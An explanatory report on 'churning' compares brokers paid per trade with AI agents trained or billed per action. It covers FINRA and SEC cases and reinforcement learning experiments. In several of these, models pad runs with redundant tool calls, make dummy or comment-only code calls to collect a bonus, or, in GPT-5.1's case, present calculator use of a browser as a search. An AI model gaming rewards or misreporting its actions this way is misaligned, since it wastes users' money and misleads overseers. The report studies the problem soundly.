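# Churning by AI agents rewarded per action instead of per outcome

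## What churning is and why payment per action invites it

Churning is a form of securities misconduct in which a stockbroker who is paid a commission on every purchase and sale makes more trades in a client's account than the client's interest calls for, in order to collect the commissions. The US securities regulator, the SEC, tells investors that a broker may be churning if he trades heavily without regard for their goals and mainly for the fees. The same problem can arise wherever one party acts for another and is paid per action. It can now arise with AI models, which carry out long tasks through many separate actions. The scores used to train them, their vendors' bills and their users' progress toward targets can all rise with the number of actions.

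Chris Kelly, then deputy head of enforcement at FINRA, the body that polices American brokerage firms, described one of its cases in *Excessive Trading*, a 2020 FINRA podcast. A broker churned the account of a 93-year-old customer, who lost more than $700,000. The broker made almost exactly that amount in commissions. Kelly explained that each commission may look harmless, but they add up, and even customers who read their statements struggle to work out the total. He said most brokers who churn live on commission, so they earn more when they trade more. He also said that the overwhelming majority of brokers have never churned an account.

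In *Churning*, Brown (1996) traced the practice to a conflict of interest built into how firms pay brokers, and attributed the harm to unnecessary trading costs rather than the number of trades itself. FINRA reserves the word "churning" for brokers who meant to defraud the customer or recklessly disregarded the customer's interests. In this report, churning means acting more than the client's interest calls for because the actor is rewarded for each action, whether or not anyone intended harm.

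### Agents, runs and rewards

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task through a series of actions. Many of these are tool calls, which are requests to outside software, for example to search the web, run code or place a trade. The full series of actions on one task is called a run (research papers also say "trajectory" or "rollout"). *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short run by a chemistry agent. The agent has to find a compound's number in a public database and then its molecular weight. It calls a lookup tool, which returns the number 612298. It uses that number in a second call, which returns the molecular weight, 217.06, and then writes the answer. Both calls were necessary because the second could not start without the number from the first.

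Developers train models for such work by reinforcement learning. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Dariani and colleagues had their model attempt each question five times. Training then compared each attempt's score with the average of the five, making attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. This procedure doesn't take into account why an attempt scored well. If the score were simply the number of tool calls, and the five attempts made 3, 3, 4, 5 and 10 calls, the average would be 5 and training would make only the ten-call attempt more likely.

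A per-action reward is a training score or payment that grows with the number of actions or steps, while an outcome reward depends only on the final result. When a system scores each step, whether the reward grows with activity can depend on whether the scores are added or averaged. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages them. If it added them instead, an agent could earn more just by continuing for longer.

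### Three payoffs that can rise with activity

The training reward is the most direct of the three. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives credit for repeatedly trying to fix a fault and testing again, which is a good habit in a programmer. But an agent can collect the credit by running the same test command several times, and the AI judge that checks for the habit may not notice the difference. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which trained models padded their solutions to maths problems with correct but unnecessary steps, or cut the steps to almost none, and raised their scores without getting more answers right. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The US standards agency, NIST, describes it as a long-known problem that developers must design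 training tasks to prevent. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the narrower term "tool-call hacking" for reward hacking by research agents.

In one experiment, Dariani and colleagues rewarded a model for each required tool call and deducted nothing for any others. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33, half of them repeats, and in 97 percent of runs it used up its budget without giving an answer. A model trained from the same starting point, but with a penalty for extra calls, settled at about three. Redundant calls earned nothing in either case, but the lack of a penalty and the chance that an extra call might be a required one were enough to cause churning. The experiment used a small model and skipped the usual warm-up on worked examples to keep it from weakening the reward's effect. The result is good evidence that this kind of reward can cause churning, but it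 doesn't show how often commercial agents behave this way.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a related habit that did reach the public. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. This had the highest rate of the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked across several GPT-5 models. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which attributes it to training, but the label alone does not establish that training rewarded searches as such.

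When training rewards an AI agent for each action, nobody makes money from the extra actions. The developer pays for the wasted computing during training, and the user waits longer afterwards. The extra actions only raise the agent's score, which strengthens its tendency to act the same way again.

When a vendor charges per action, churning earns it money at the client's expense. Many vendors bill by the token, the word fragment in which language models read and write. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent on such terms has reason to be wordy, to "overthink" simple problems, or to switch covertly to a cheaper model. It is less clear how the price comes to affect the agent's behaviour. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that an agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of the task. It concedes that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide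 them, but argues that providers may pass on their own aims by design or through training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) is stricter, counting a contract as an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, can respond to it. A price per token therefore does not by itself change the behaviour of a finished model that cannot respond to it, but it does give the vendor a reason to leave wordiness uncorrected in the next model.

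The last possibility is a target, set through a manager or a ranking, for the agent or for the people who use it. In May 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use. Amazon had told them that the ranking would not count in performance reviews, but several suspected that managers watched it anyway. At Meta, an employee had built a similar leaderboard covering about 85,000 colleagues, and its total passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. According to The Decoder, some Meta employees left agents running for hours to pad their numbers. The employer pays for this extra use, which raises the employee's standing and the token supplier's revenue.

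Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, defended the thinking behind such rankings by saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive for it. He may well be right about the engineer, but a ranking by tokens could place a colleague whose agent ran all night and accomplished nothing just as high. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped the tracking by July.

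### A worked example

Some small numbers make the conflict exact. A client hires an agent to research a question. The first action is worth 10 to the client, the second 6, the third 3, the fourth 1, and every later one nothing. The client pays 2 for each action. Performing one costs the agent 0.5, so the agent keeps 1.5 each time. ("The agent" here includes whoever collects its fees.)

| Actions taken | Total worth to the client | Client pays | Client's net | Agent's net |
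|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 |

The client should want an action as long as it is worth more than its price of 2, which means three actions and a net gain of 13. The agent should want to keep going indefinitely, because every action earns a fee of 2 and costs it only 0.5 to perform. After ten actions the agent has made 15 and the client's net gain has fallen to zero. The research the client receives is still complete and correct, so someone who inspected only the final product would find no fault in it.

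If the agent instead receives 30 percent of the finished work's value and no fee per action, the third action earns it 0.9 and costs it 0.5, so the agent goes ahead. The fourth would earn only 0.3, less than it costs, so the agent stops after three, as the client wanted. This result depends on the percentage and on someone being able to measure the work's value.

### When an action is needless

An action is needless if removing it from the run, with everything else unchanged, would leave the person served with a result that is as good or better, counting what they pay as part of the result. In the example, the fifth action and all later ones are needless because they add nothing. The fourth is also needless, because without it the client would lose 1 in value but save 2 in fees. At a price below 1, the fourth action would not be needless, so whether an action is needless can depend on its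 price.

Whether an action is churning always depends on how the same run would have gone without it, so the overall result doesn't settle the question. The SEC's *Investor Alert* on excessive trading says that a broker's trading can be excessive even while the account gains value, because the account might have gained more without that trading.

The test has to remove one action at a time and look again after each removal, because if an agent runs the same search twice, either search could go without loss, but not both. Checks are harder to test this way. A check that finds no error changes nothing and always looks needless in hindsight, yet a sensible client pays for some checking. It is fairer to judge a check by whether runs with it turn out better on average than runs without it, after subtracting its cost.

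### How far the comparison with brokers goes

Much of the comparison holds. In both cases, a client hands over a task, cannot easily judge whether each step was necessary, and bears costs that are individually small. A payoff that rises with activity also conflicts with the client's interest in both cases, and the arithmetic in the example is the same for trades and tool calls.

The first difference between brokers and trained models is that a broker knows what earns him his commission and can decline to chase it, as most brokers do. A model can learn to churn without any intent or concept of reward. If some training runs happen to contain redundant calls and those runs score well, training makes redundant calls more common. Models also have no counterpart to the honest majority of brokers, because training reinforces whatever high-scoring behaviour turns up.

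The two incentives also act at different times. A commission influences a broker when he makes the trade, so he loses his reason to churn if his firm moves him to a salary. A training reward shapes the agent's behavior before any client uses it, and the agent may keep making extra calls even for a client who pays a flat fee. Changing the pricing will not stop this, though retraining might. Unlike with a broker, however, a developer can test the incentive by changing the reward, training the model again and counting the calls, as Dariani and colleagues did.

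*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that economists and lawyers design incentives to harness self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that agents' failures often come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. The point about competence is fair. An agent may repeat a search because it failed to use the first result. The extra call is then needless, but it isn't churning, because no payoff produced it. A high count of actions therefore doesn't prove that a per-action reward caused it. The point about self-interest carries less weight here. The same work quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey as saying that robots will maximise whatever their makers program them to maximise. If that quantity rises with the number of actions, this is enough to make an agent behave as the broker does, even if it lacks the broker's motive.

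There are four competing proposals for dealing with churning. One is to reward only outcomes. Another is to keep rewarding steps but add rules against padding. A third is to deduct from the agent's reward for each action, and the last is to leave the reward as it is and supervise the agent's activity, much as brokerage firms supervise their brokers. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether agents rewarded only for outcomes still act needlessly, whether deductions make agents do too little, and whether anyone can define an outcome well enough to reward it.

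## How securities regulators prove and measure excessive trading

Frequent trading alone does not prove that a broker churned an account, because the client may have wanted to trade often, or the broker may have sincerely believed in the strategy. American regulators can charge the broker with fraud, which requires showing intent, or with recommending more trading than was in the client's interest, which does not. They rely on the same few measurements of the account for both charges.

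### Churning as fraud

FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026), which closed a case against the New York brokerage firm Reid & Rudiger, lists three elements of churning:

- The broker controls the account, formally or in practice.
- The trading is excessive in light of the client's investment profile.
- The broker intends to defraud the client or recklessly disregards the client's interests. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter.

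A broker who meets all three breaks section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which prohibits deception in the buying and selling of securities.

Control is easy to prove if the client authorized the broker in writing to trade without asking, but Brown reports that such authorizations are rare in these disputes. Without one, the regulator has to show that the broker made the decisions in practice. This depends on how experienced the client was, whether she did her own research, and how often she accepted the broker's proposals. At Reid & Rudiger, brokers proposed 98 percent of the trades in the accounts concerned and the clients routinely agreed, which FINRA treated as control. Turning down an occasional proposal does not prove that the client was in control.

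Whether trading is excessive depends on the client's age, finances, goals and tolerance for risk. Trading that is excessive for a retiree living on her savings may be acceptable for a young executive who speculates with a small part of his wealth.

According to Brown, control is usually the most contested element of churning, and most courts infer intent once the regulator or client has proved control and excessive trading. That inference is reasonable for a person who sets his own commissions and sees them come in. The two brokers at Reid & Rudiger each had about thirty years' experience but had never calculated what their trading cost any client as a percentage of the account. FINRA called this wilful blindness and treated it as evidence of intent.

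### The test without intent

Since 30 June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has covered brokers' recommendations to retail customers, meaning people who invest for personal, family or household purposes. The eCFR's *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended trades is not excessive and is in the client's best interest "when taken together", even if each trade would be fine alone. A regulator therefore doesn't have to show that any individual trade was bad. It also doesn't have to prove control or intent.

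FINRA Rule 2111 contains a similar test, though many web pages still quote an outdated version. From May 2014 to June 2020, the test applied only to brokers with "actual or de facto control" of the account. A broker without control could therefore recommend a plainly excessive series of trades without breaking the rule, so FINRA (2020) filed to remove the requirement. The current text, in FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, does not include it. Rule 2111 does not apply where the SEC's Regulation Best Interest does, so it now matters mainly for clients who are not retail customers. For example, FINRA applied it to two of the Reid & Rudiger clients, which were not natural persons.

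| | Churning as fraud | Regulation Best Interest | Rule 2111 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading excessive for this client | Required | Required | Required |
| Broker controlled the account | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Intent or recklessness | Required | Not required | Not required |

Intent still affects the punishment. In the 2020 FINRA podcast, Chris Kelly said that the usual sanction for churning was a bar from the industry. For excessive trading without intent, he said, the guidelines recommended a suspension of up to two years, or a bar in aggravated cases.

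### Turnover and cost

Regulators measure trading with two ratios, both stated per year:

Turnover rate = (total purchases ÷ average equity) × (12 ÷ number of months)

Cost-to-equity ratio = (total trading costs ÷ average equity) × (12 ÷ number of months)

Equity is what the client would have left after selling everything and repaying any money borrowed to buy securities. Suppose an account has average equity of $100,000, and over a year the broker buys $900,000 of securities and incurs $24,000 in costs. Turnover is 900,000 ÷ 100,000, or 9, so the broker has replaced the whole account about every six weeks. The cost-to-equity ratio is 24,000 ÷ 100,000, or 24 percent, which is the return the client needs to break even. Brown put the long-run average return on common stocks at about 12 percent a year. If the client's stocks returned 12 percent, she would gain $12,000 before costs but finish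 the year with a $12,000 loss.

Borrowing raises both ratios. If the client borrows another $100,000 against the account, replacing everything in it once means buying $200,000 of securities. Turnover is then 2 on the same equity, and the commissions double.

The usual guideposts are a turnover of 6 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 20 percent. FINRA's order treats either one as a general indication of excessive trading, and the example account exceeds both. The turnover figure goes back to a 1967 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Brown identifies as the apparent origin of much of the later case law. The note concluded from SEC cases that turning over an account more than once every two months was likely to count as excessive. Lawyers later developed this into a "2-4-6" scale, on which a turnover above 2 suggests active trading, 4 raises a presumption of excessive trading, and anything above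 6 is conclusive. The turnover guidepost therefore summarises past decisions and is not based on how much trading serves a client.

Courts have found brokers liable when the turnover rate was below 6 and the cost-to-equity ratio was below 20 percent, and Kelly said that a firm relying only on an alert at those levels would probably be supervising its brokers inadequately. He had seen brokers trade just under the alert, or abuse only one or two clients who seemed unlikely to complain and then move on to others. Some switched clients between mutual funds and other long-term products with high commissions, which can cost a client a lot of money without much turnover.

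Rule 2111 also names in-and-out trading as evidence of excessive trading. In-and-out trading means buying a security, selling it a short time later and soon buying it back. Suppose a broker charges 1.5 percent on each trade, sells a client's $10,000 holding and buys it back two weeks later at the same price. The client has paid $300 and owns what she owned before, so these two trades come close to a pure case of needless action.

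### What the cases look like

At Reid & Rudiger, Edward Rudiger and Clifford Reid repeatedly bought large positions in well-known companies for clients and sold them, generally after one to three months. They typically charged 2 to 4 percent on each purchase and each sale, and nearly always another $99 per trade. Across 20 accounts traded between 2018 and 2023, turnover ranged from 6.92 to 17.33 and the cost-to-equity ratio from 34.85 to 111.59 percent.

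The worst of these ratios belonged to a client born in 1944, whom the order calls Customer A. The account averaged $14,228 and paid $18,523 in costs over 14 calendar months, which is 130 percent of the average balance, or 112 percent when scaled to a year. Rudiger made only 21 trades in that time, fewer than two a month, so a supervisor who only counted trades would have had little reason to worry. The stocks he chose rose overall, but the costs turned the gain into a loss of $16,350.

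Rudiger's 15 accounts together paid $2.05 million in costs and lost $2.00 million, so his trades roughly broke even before costs. Reid's five accounts paid $150,000 in costs and lost $703,000, so most of their loss came from bad investments. Both men traded excessively by FINRA's measures. A client's loss is therefore a poor measure of the harm from churning.

FINRA found churning, with intent or recklessness, in eight of the 20 accounts. The ratios alone do not explain which eight. FINRA included an account with a turnover of 11.26 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 72 percent but left out one with higher ratios, 16.09 and 102 percent. It gave no reason for the difference, and in a settlement its charges may reflect what it could prove about each client.

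In March 2018 FINRA's examiners sent the firm a list of 15 accounts that were already over both guideposts. At least seven were Rudiger's, and he kept trading those seven excessively. The firm's compliance chief knew she could order reports showing both ratios but never did. Its majority owner, Marc Harrison, reviewed about half of the two brokers' trades before they went through, but his only check on commissions was that a sale and the purchase it funded together cost no more than 5 percent. Reviewing actions one at a time cannot detect churning if each action looks acceptable alone. A swap costing 4.9 percent would always pass Harrison's check, but nine such swaps of the whole account in a year would cost the client 44 percent of it.

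FINRA expelled the firm and barred both brokers for life from working at any member firm. It suspended the compliance chief and Harrison from supervisory roles for three months and fined them $5,000 each. All settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In *SEC v. Fowler* (2021), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, Donald Fowler's customer accounts had an average turnover of 116 and needed a return of 142.6 percent to break even. His firm regarded a turnover of 4 as high for a conservative account. The trial focused on thirteen customers, who lost $467,627 between them.

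The SEC dropped its churning claim against Fowler before trial, and the court found no explanation in the record. The SEC won by persuading the jury that Fowler had recommended a strategy unsuitable for any customer, traded without permission and misled his clients. Fowler objected that the SEC had passed off a churning claim as a suitability claim to avoid proving that he controlled the accounts. The court answered that the same conduct can support both claims, and that a suitability claim doesn't require control because it rests on the broker's recommendation. Intent still mattered because this was a fraud case, and the SEC alleged that Fowler knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the strategy was bound to lose money.

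Fowler had to give up $107,591 in gains, plus interest, and pay a penalty of $1.95 million, about eighteen times as much. Other brokers have received lighter penalties. Lofchie's *FINRA Suspends Brokers for Excessive Trading* describes a broker who produced turnover as high as 35 and cost-to-equity ratios up to 171 percent in four customers' accounts, generating $365,344 in commissions. FINRA suspended him for nine months, fined him $10,000 and ordered him to repay $69,830 plus interest. Lofchie calls trading at this level a form of theft and thinks such a small fine sends the wrong message. He has a point, although brokers usually share commissions with their firms and a nine-month suspension also costs income. A broker who expects to repay only about a fifth of the commissions if caught still has some reason to churn.

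Regulators also punish firms whose staff fail to check for excessive trading. According to InvestmentNews' *Finra fines broker-dealer $475k over churning supervision failures*, four brokers at a firm called Western traded nine accounts excessively between 2016 and 2019, with an average turnover of 8 and an average cost-to-equity ratio of 30 percent. The clients paid more than $2.5 million in trading costs. FINRA found that Western's written procedures did not equip supervisors to recognise the two ratios as warning signs, and that the firm failed to respond reasonably to trading in about a hundred accounts.

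In a larger case, FINRA found that a branch manager at Spartan Capital failed to supervise trading in 114 accounts, which paid nearly $10 million in costs, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Branch Manager Suspended at Firm Accused of Widespread Churning* (2026). FINRA alleges that Spartan's whole business model relied on trading misconduct. FX News Group's *FINRA suspends, fines former Spartan Capital Securities’ branch manager* reports that the firm and its managers allegedly ignored warnings, including FINRA's own notices that Spartan's brokers were trading excessively.

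### Brown's case against turnover

Brown argued in 1996 that courts were paying too much attention to turnover, since churning harms clients through its cost. When courts developed their standards, commission rates were fixed, so turnover and cost rose together. Once firms could set their own rates and brokers began selling a wider range of products, the same turnover could cost a client a little or a lot. By Brown's figures, replacing a portfolio of listed shares cost about 3 percent, while replacing a portfolio of mutual funds could cost 8 percent. With some options strategies, turnover could even be zero, because the formula counts only purchases. A broker can sell call options for a client and let them expire, collecting a commission on each sale without buying anything.

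The two ratios are connected by a simple identity:

Cost-to-equity ratio = turnover rate × cost per turnover

Here one turnover means buying and selling everything in the account once. In the example account, dividing 24 percent by 9 turnovers gives about 2.7 percent per turnover. The same division shows how differently the cases above arose. The last column is approximate for averages across several accounts.

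| Accounts | Turnover rate | Cost-to-equity ratio | Cost per turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example account | 9 | 24% | 2.7% |
| Rudiger's Customer A | 17.1 | 111.6% | 6.5% |
| Fowler's customers, average | 116 | 142.6% | 1.2% |
| Western's nine accounts, average | 8 | 30% | 3.8% |
| Brown's 23 churning cases, average | 7.9 | 30.5% | 4.0% |
| Typical stock mutual fund, from Brown | 0.9 | 0.36% | 0.4% |

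Turnover in the accounts of Fowler's customers was nearly seven times that in Customer A's, but their costs were only about a quarter higher relative to their equity. Comparing the cases by turnover alone would greatly overstate the difference in harm to the clients.

Brown compared turnover with costs in 23 churning cases from the 1980s and early 1990s. Differences in turnover explained only about half of the variation in costs, and differences in commission rates explained the rest. At the extremes in this sample, a turnover of 4 could mean yearly costs of 8 percent or nearly 30 percent. Turnover was below 6 in eight of the 23 cases, so a court that used 6 as a strict cutoff would have missed them.

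Brown proposed instead that commissions above about 12 percent of equity be treated as excessive in an ordinary investment account, because a client who pays more than stocks earn on average cannot expect to make a profit. Although this limit is stricter than the 20 percent guidepost FINRA uses today, Brown considered it generous to brokers. Earlier critics Winslow and Anderson had argued that a turnover of about 3 should be nearly conclusive evidence of excessive trading, and in an account holding only listed shares that turnover would cost just 9 percent. Brown added that 12 percent is more than thirty times what a typical mutual fund pays to trade.

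The argument against relying on turnover alone seems right, and FINRA now routinely reports both ratios. The evidence for a 12 percent limit is weaker. In 21 of Brown's 23 cases the broker paid a settlement or was otherwise penalized, and the sample included no honestly run brokerage accounts for comparison, so it cannot show how often the limit would flag an honest broker.

Cost-to-equity also has a weakness, because it rises with high prices as well as with needless trades. At a more ordinary 3 percent per turnover, Customer A would have paid about 51 percent a year instead of 112. Rudiger was trading far too much and also charging too much for each trade, and both ratios are needed to separate the two problems. Brown also warned against including interest on borrowed money, because a client can owe interest in a month with no trades. FINRA does include it, but interest made up less than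 a tenth of the costs in Rudiger's accounts, so leaving it out would change little. Neither ratio detects the opposite abuse, in which a broker collects a flat fee and leaves the account idle.

### Active strategies and willing clients

Accused brokers often reply that they were following an active strategy. Fowler called his "event-driven" and traded on events in the financial news that he thought stock prices did not yet fully reflect. Rudiger and Reid based their recommendations on Harrison's research into companies' finances and price movements. A broker may well believe in such a method, and it may even pick good stocks, as Rudiger's did for Customer A, but it has to earn more than it costs. The SEC had to prove only that no reasonable person could expect Fowler's method to overcome costs on that scale, not that his idea for choosing stocks was foolish.

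The defence is much stronger when trading is cheap. Brown compared two accounts, each with a turnover of 4. At institutional rates, the trading costs 1.6 percent a year, which he thought was probably too high but nowhere near fraud. At 3 percent per turnover, it costs 12 percent a year, which might well be fraudulent. The example account's turnover of 9 would cost only 3.6 percent a year at institutional rates, which a client who likes to speculate could reasonably accept. A rule based on turnover would not distinguish between Brown's two accounts, which is another reason to prefer the cost ratio.

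Consent is harder to assess. Most of the Reid & Rudiger clients had paperwork listing speculation as their objective and a high or maximum tolerance for risk, and according to its written procedures, the firm made clear to clients that heavy trading costs more. FINRA replied that clients who accept investment risk have not thereby agreed to costs that make a profit virtually impossible. Taking a risk gives an investor the chance of a larger gain, while paying a needless commission gives her nothing.

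It's also doubtful how much these clients knew. On most trades the firm took its pay as a markup in the price, and the confirmations showed this only as an amount per share, with no total. At least two clients thought the $99 charge was the whole commission.

Fowler wanted to show the jury that his customers were sophisticated, as evidence that he had not controlled their accounts. The trial judge ruled this irrelevant because a customer's experience does not excuse a broker who misleads them. Under the older fraud test, a well-informed client who weighed each proposal might have been in control of the account, which would defeat a churning claim. Under Regulation Best Interest, the broker needs a reasonable basis for the recommendations even if the client knowingly agreed to every one. The rule covers only what brokers recommend, so customers can still trade heavily on their own initiative,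 though some will find it paternalistic.

### How these rules apply to AI agents

FINRA (2025) warned in its annual oversight report that December that "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions" could lead an AI agent to optimise its decisions in ways that harm investors, firms or markets. It gave no example, but a reward that grows with each trade would be an obvious one. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to keep a human involved and how to restrict what agents can do. These suggestions created no new obligations, but FINRA holds that its existing rules apply to AI as to any other tool. Its member firms were then using generative AI mostly for internal work, above all for summarising documents, so the warning was about a future risk.

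Suppose a brokerage firm lets an agent recommend trades to clients, and the agent was trained with a reward for every trade a client accepted. After a year, the typical client's account has a turnover of 9 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 24 percent. A regulator could prove control and excessive trading much as it would against a human broker, by showing who proposed the trades and what they cost. Intent would be harder to prove. Reid & Rudiger was liable for churning because its brokers acted on its behalf with intent or recklessness. If a trained model churns without intent, the firm has no guilty party whose conduct it must answer for.

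The regulator would have to look for intent or recklessness among people instead, such as the engineers who chose the reward or the managers who saw the costs and let the trading continue. Recklessness looks more promising. If two brokers were wilfully blind because they never added up their clients' costs, a regulator could argue the same about a firm that rewarded its agent per trade and never calculated the ratios. None of the cases above involved an AI agent, so it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

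Courts should also hesitate to infer intent from account control and excessive trading when the trader is an AI agent, although Brown says most courts do so with human brokers. An agent could trade excessively because of a reward whose designers did not foresee that result, or because it is incompetent.

Rules that don't require proof of intent fit this situation better. Regulation Best Interest binds the firm as well as its staff, so a firm that recommends trades through an agent needs a reasonable basis for believing that the series of trades is not excessive, and it would struggle to show one if nobody had checked the cumulative costs. Rule 2111 imposes a similar duty toward clients whom the SEC's rule doesn't cover. FINRA's Rule 3110, which the compliance chief and Harrison broke at Reid & Rudiger, requires every firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. None of these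 rules covers an agent that pads a research task with needless searches, but someone supervising such an agent could calculate similar ratios from its logs.

Even for securities, the wording of Regulation Best Interest leaves gaps. Its definition of a conflict of interest covers only the interests of firms and natural persons, even though its reference to interests that might sway a broker "consciously or unconsciously" seems to fit a trained model. A firm's duty to mitigate conflicts, rather than just disclose them, is narrower still and covers only incentives for natural persons. Read literally, the regulation could require a firm to restrain a bonus that tempts its human brokers to overtrade but not a training reward that has the same effect on its AI agent. The firm would still have to disclose or eliminate its own interest in the commissions, and it still could not recommend excessive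 trading.

The other gap concerns agents that investors bring themselves. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* explains that the rule applies to a firm only if that firm made a recommendation. An investor might connect a software company's agent to her self-directed account and let it trade all day. The brokerage firm would collect any per-trade charges, but if it recommended nothing, the rule would not require it to ask whether the trading was excessive.

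## The case for rewarding outcomes only

Securities regulators let brokers earn commissions and try to catch those who abuse them. Supporters of outcome rewards would instead remove the reward for each action. They argue that an agent learns to do whatever raises its score, whether or not that helps anyone, so developers should score only the result. An agent might still take needless actions, but they would not raise its score.

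Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyesV2*, trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code and searching the web. They tried a bonus for using tools, but it went wrong, and they settled on two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards only outcome and format, and adjusts how often the model sees each kind of training question instead of adjusting the reward. Most systems of this kind include a format reward because the software has to be able to find the answer and read the tool calls, so "outcome only" usually means outcome plus format in practice.

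A developer who rewards an AI agent for tool calls while hoping for good answers is making a mistake that was described long before AI agents existed. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of organisations making the same mistake. Universities, for example, hoped that professors would teach well but rewarded them mainly for research, so professors who neglected their teaching were responding sensibly to the rewards.

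In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for her time, paying more for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill her pupils for the test and neglect teaching creative thinking. So the employer sometimes does better to pay a fixed wage.

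Holmström and Milgrom's theory supports only half of the case for rewarding outcomes. Their warning covers any measure that captures only part of what the client wants. A reward for tool calls has this defect because a log counts the calls exactly but doesn't show whether they were useful. But a reward for outcomes can have it too, if a test score or other check of the final answer misses part of what the client wants. A developer can't avoid the problem by giving every run the same reward, as a fixed wage would, because reinforcement learning needs some runs to score better than others.

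### The arithmetic of a tool bonus

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Like the training in Dariani and colleagues' experiment, it compares each run's score with the average for a group of runs on the same task, often eight or sixteen. The difference, measured in standard deviations, is the run's "advantage":

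Advantage = (run's score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training pushes the model toward what it did in that run if the advantage is positive, and away from it if the advantage is negative. The push is stronger the further the advantage is from zero, within a limit on how much one update can change the model.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and the developer adds 0.1 for each tool call, up to 20 calls. The table shows four runs of one task under three rewards, with each run's advantage in brackets.

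| Run | Outcome only | 0.1 per call on every run | 0.1 per call on correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 3 calls | 1.0 (+1.00) | 1.3 (−0.35) | 1.3 (+0.18) |
| Correct, 20 calls | 1.0 (+1.00) | 3.0 (+1.37) | 3.0 (+1.56) |
| Wrong, 3 calls | 0.0 (−1.00) | 0.3 (−1.37) | 0.0 (−0.87) |
| Wrong, 20 calls | 0.0 (−1.00) | 2.0 (+0.35) | 0.0 (−0.87) |

If every call earns a bonus of 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer after 20 calls scores 2.0 and a correct one after three calls scores 1.3. Training then makes the long failure more likely and the short success less likely.

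One fix is to give the per-call bonus only when the answer is correct. *PyVision-RL* (2026) uses this reward, at 0.1 per call, to stop its model from gradually giving up its tools, and describes the condition as a way to encourage tool use without rewarding unproductive calls. The condition removes the bonus from wrong runs, but on a correct run an unproductive call still adds as much reward as a useful one. In the table, the padded success gets more than eight times the push of the short one.

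Padding can increase an agent's reward even when it makes the agent less accurate. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time after three calls scores 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17, on average. If 17 more calls lowered its accuracy to 40 percent, it would average 0.4 × 3.0, or 1.20. *PyVision-RL* nevertheless reports a gain of 7.3 percent over a standard open model on a test of agentic reasoning, so a reward with this flaw doesn't necessarily ruin training.

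Making the bonus smaller doesn't help when all the runs in a group are correct. Suppose all four runs are correct and make 3, 3, 4 and 5 calls. Their scores differ only because of the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up. The five-call run gets an advantage of about 1.5 whether each call earns 0.1 or 0.001. Under an outcome reward, the four scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation only when it is greater than 1.

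Another fix is to give a single bonus per run, however many calls the model makes. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave one to a model that could zoom in on parts of an image, provided that it zoomed in at least once and answered correctly. A run with 20 calls then scores no higher than a run with one. But a correct run with one call still scores higher than a correct run with none, even on a question that needs no tool. Since the call doesn't have to accomplish anything, the easiest way to get the bonus on a correct run is to make one dummy call.

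### Rewarded activity that became empty

Hong and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open image-reading model, by reinforcement learning with no tool bonus. It wrote some code early on, much of it broken, then stopped writing code and answered directly. When they added the bonus from *DeepEyes*, the model at first wrote correct, working code. With more training, it settled on writing exactly one block of code per question, typically containing only placeholder comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program.

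*CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from a training log. The model, which also answers questions about images by writing code, was being trained with a bonus like the one in *DeepEyes*. It answered one question correctly, with 5. It also wrote a code block containing only a comment that the task needed no code, and the log recorded a tool success rate of 100 percent.

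That log is a single example, but Song and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They took a model already trained on worked examples, trained copies of it further with different rewards, and tested the copies on seven benchmarks covering counting, visual search and maths. The copy rewarded only for outcome and format averaged 66.8 percent accuracy and 1.42 turns per question, where a turn is one round of reasoning that may include running code. Adding the bonus raised the average to 2.26 turns and lowered accuracy to 65.6 percent.

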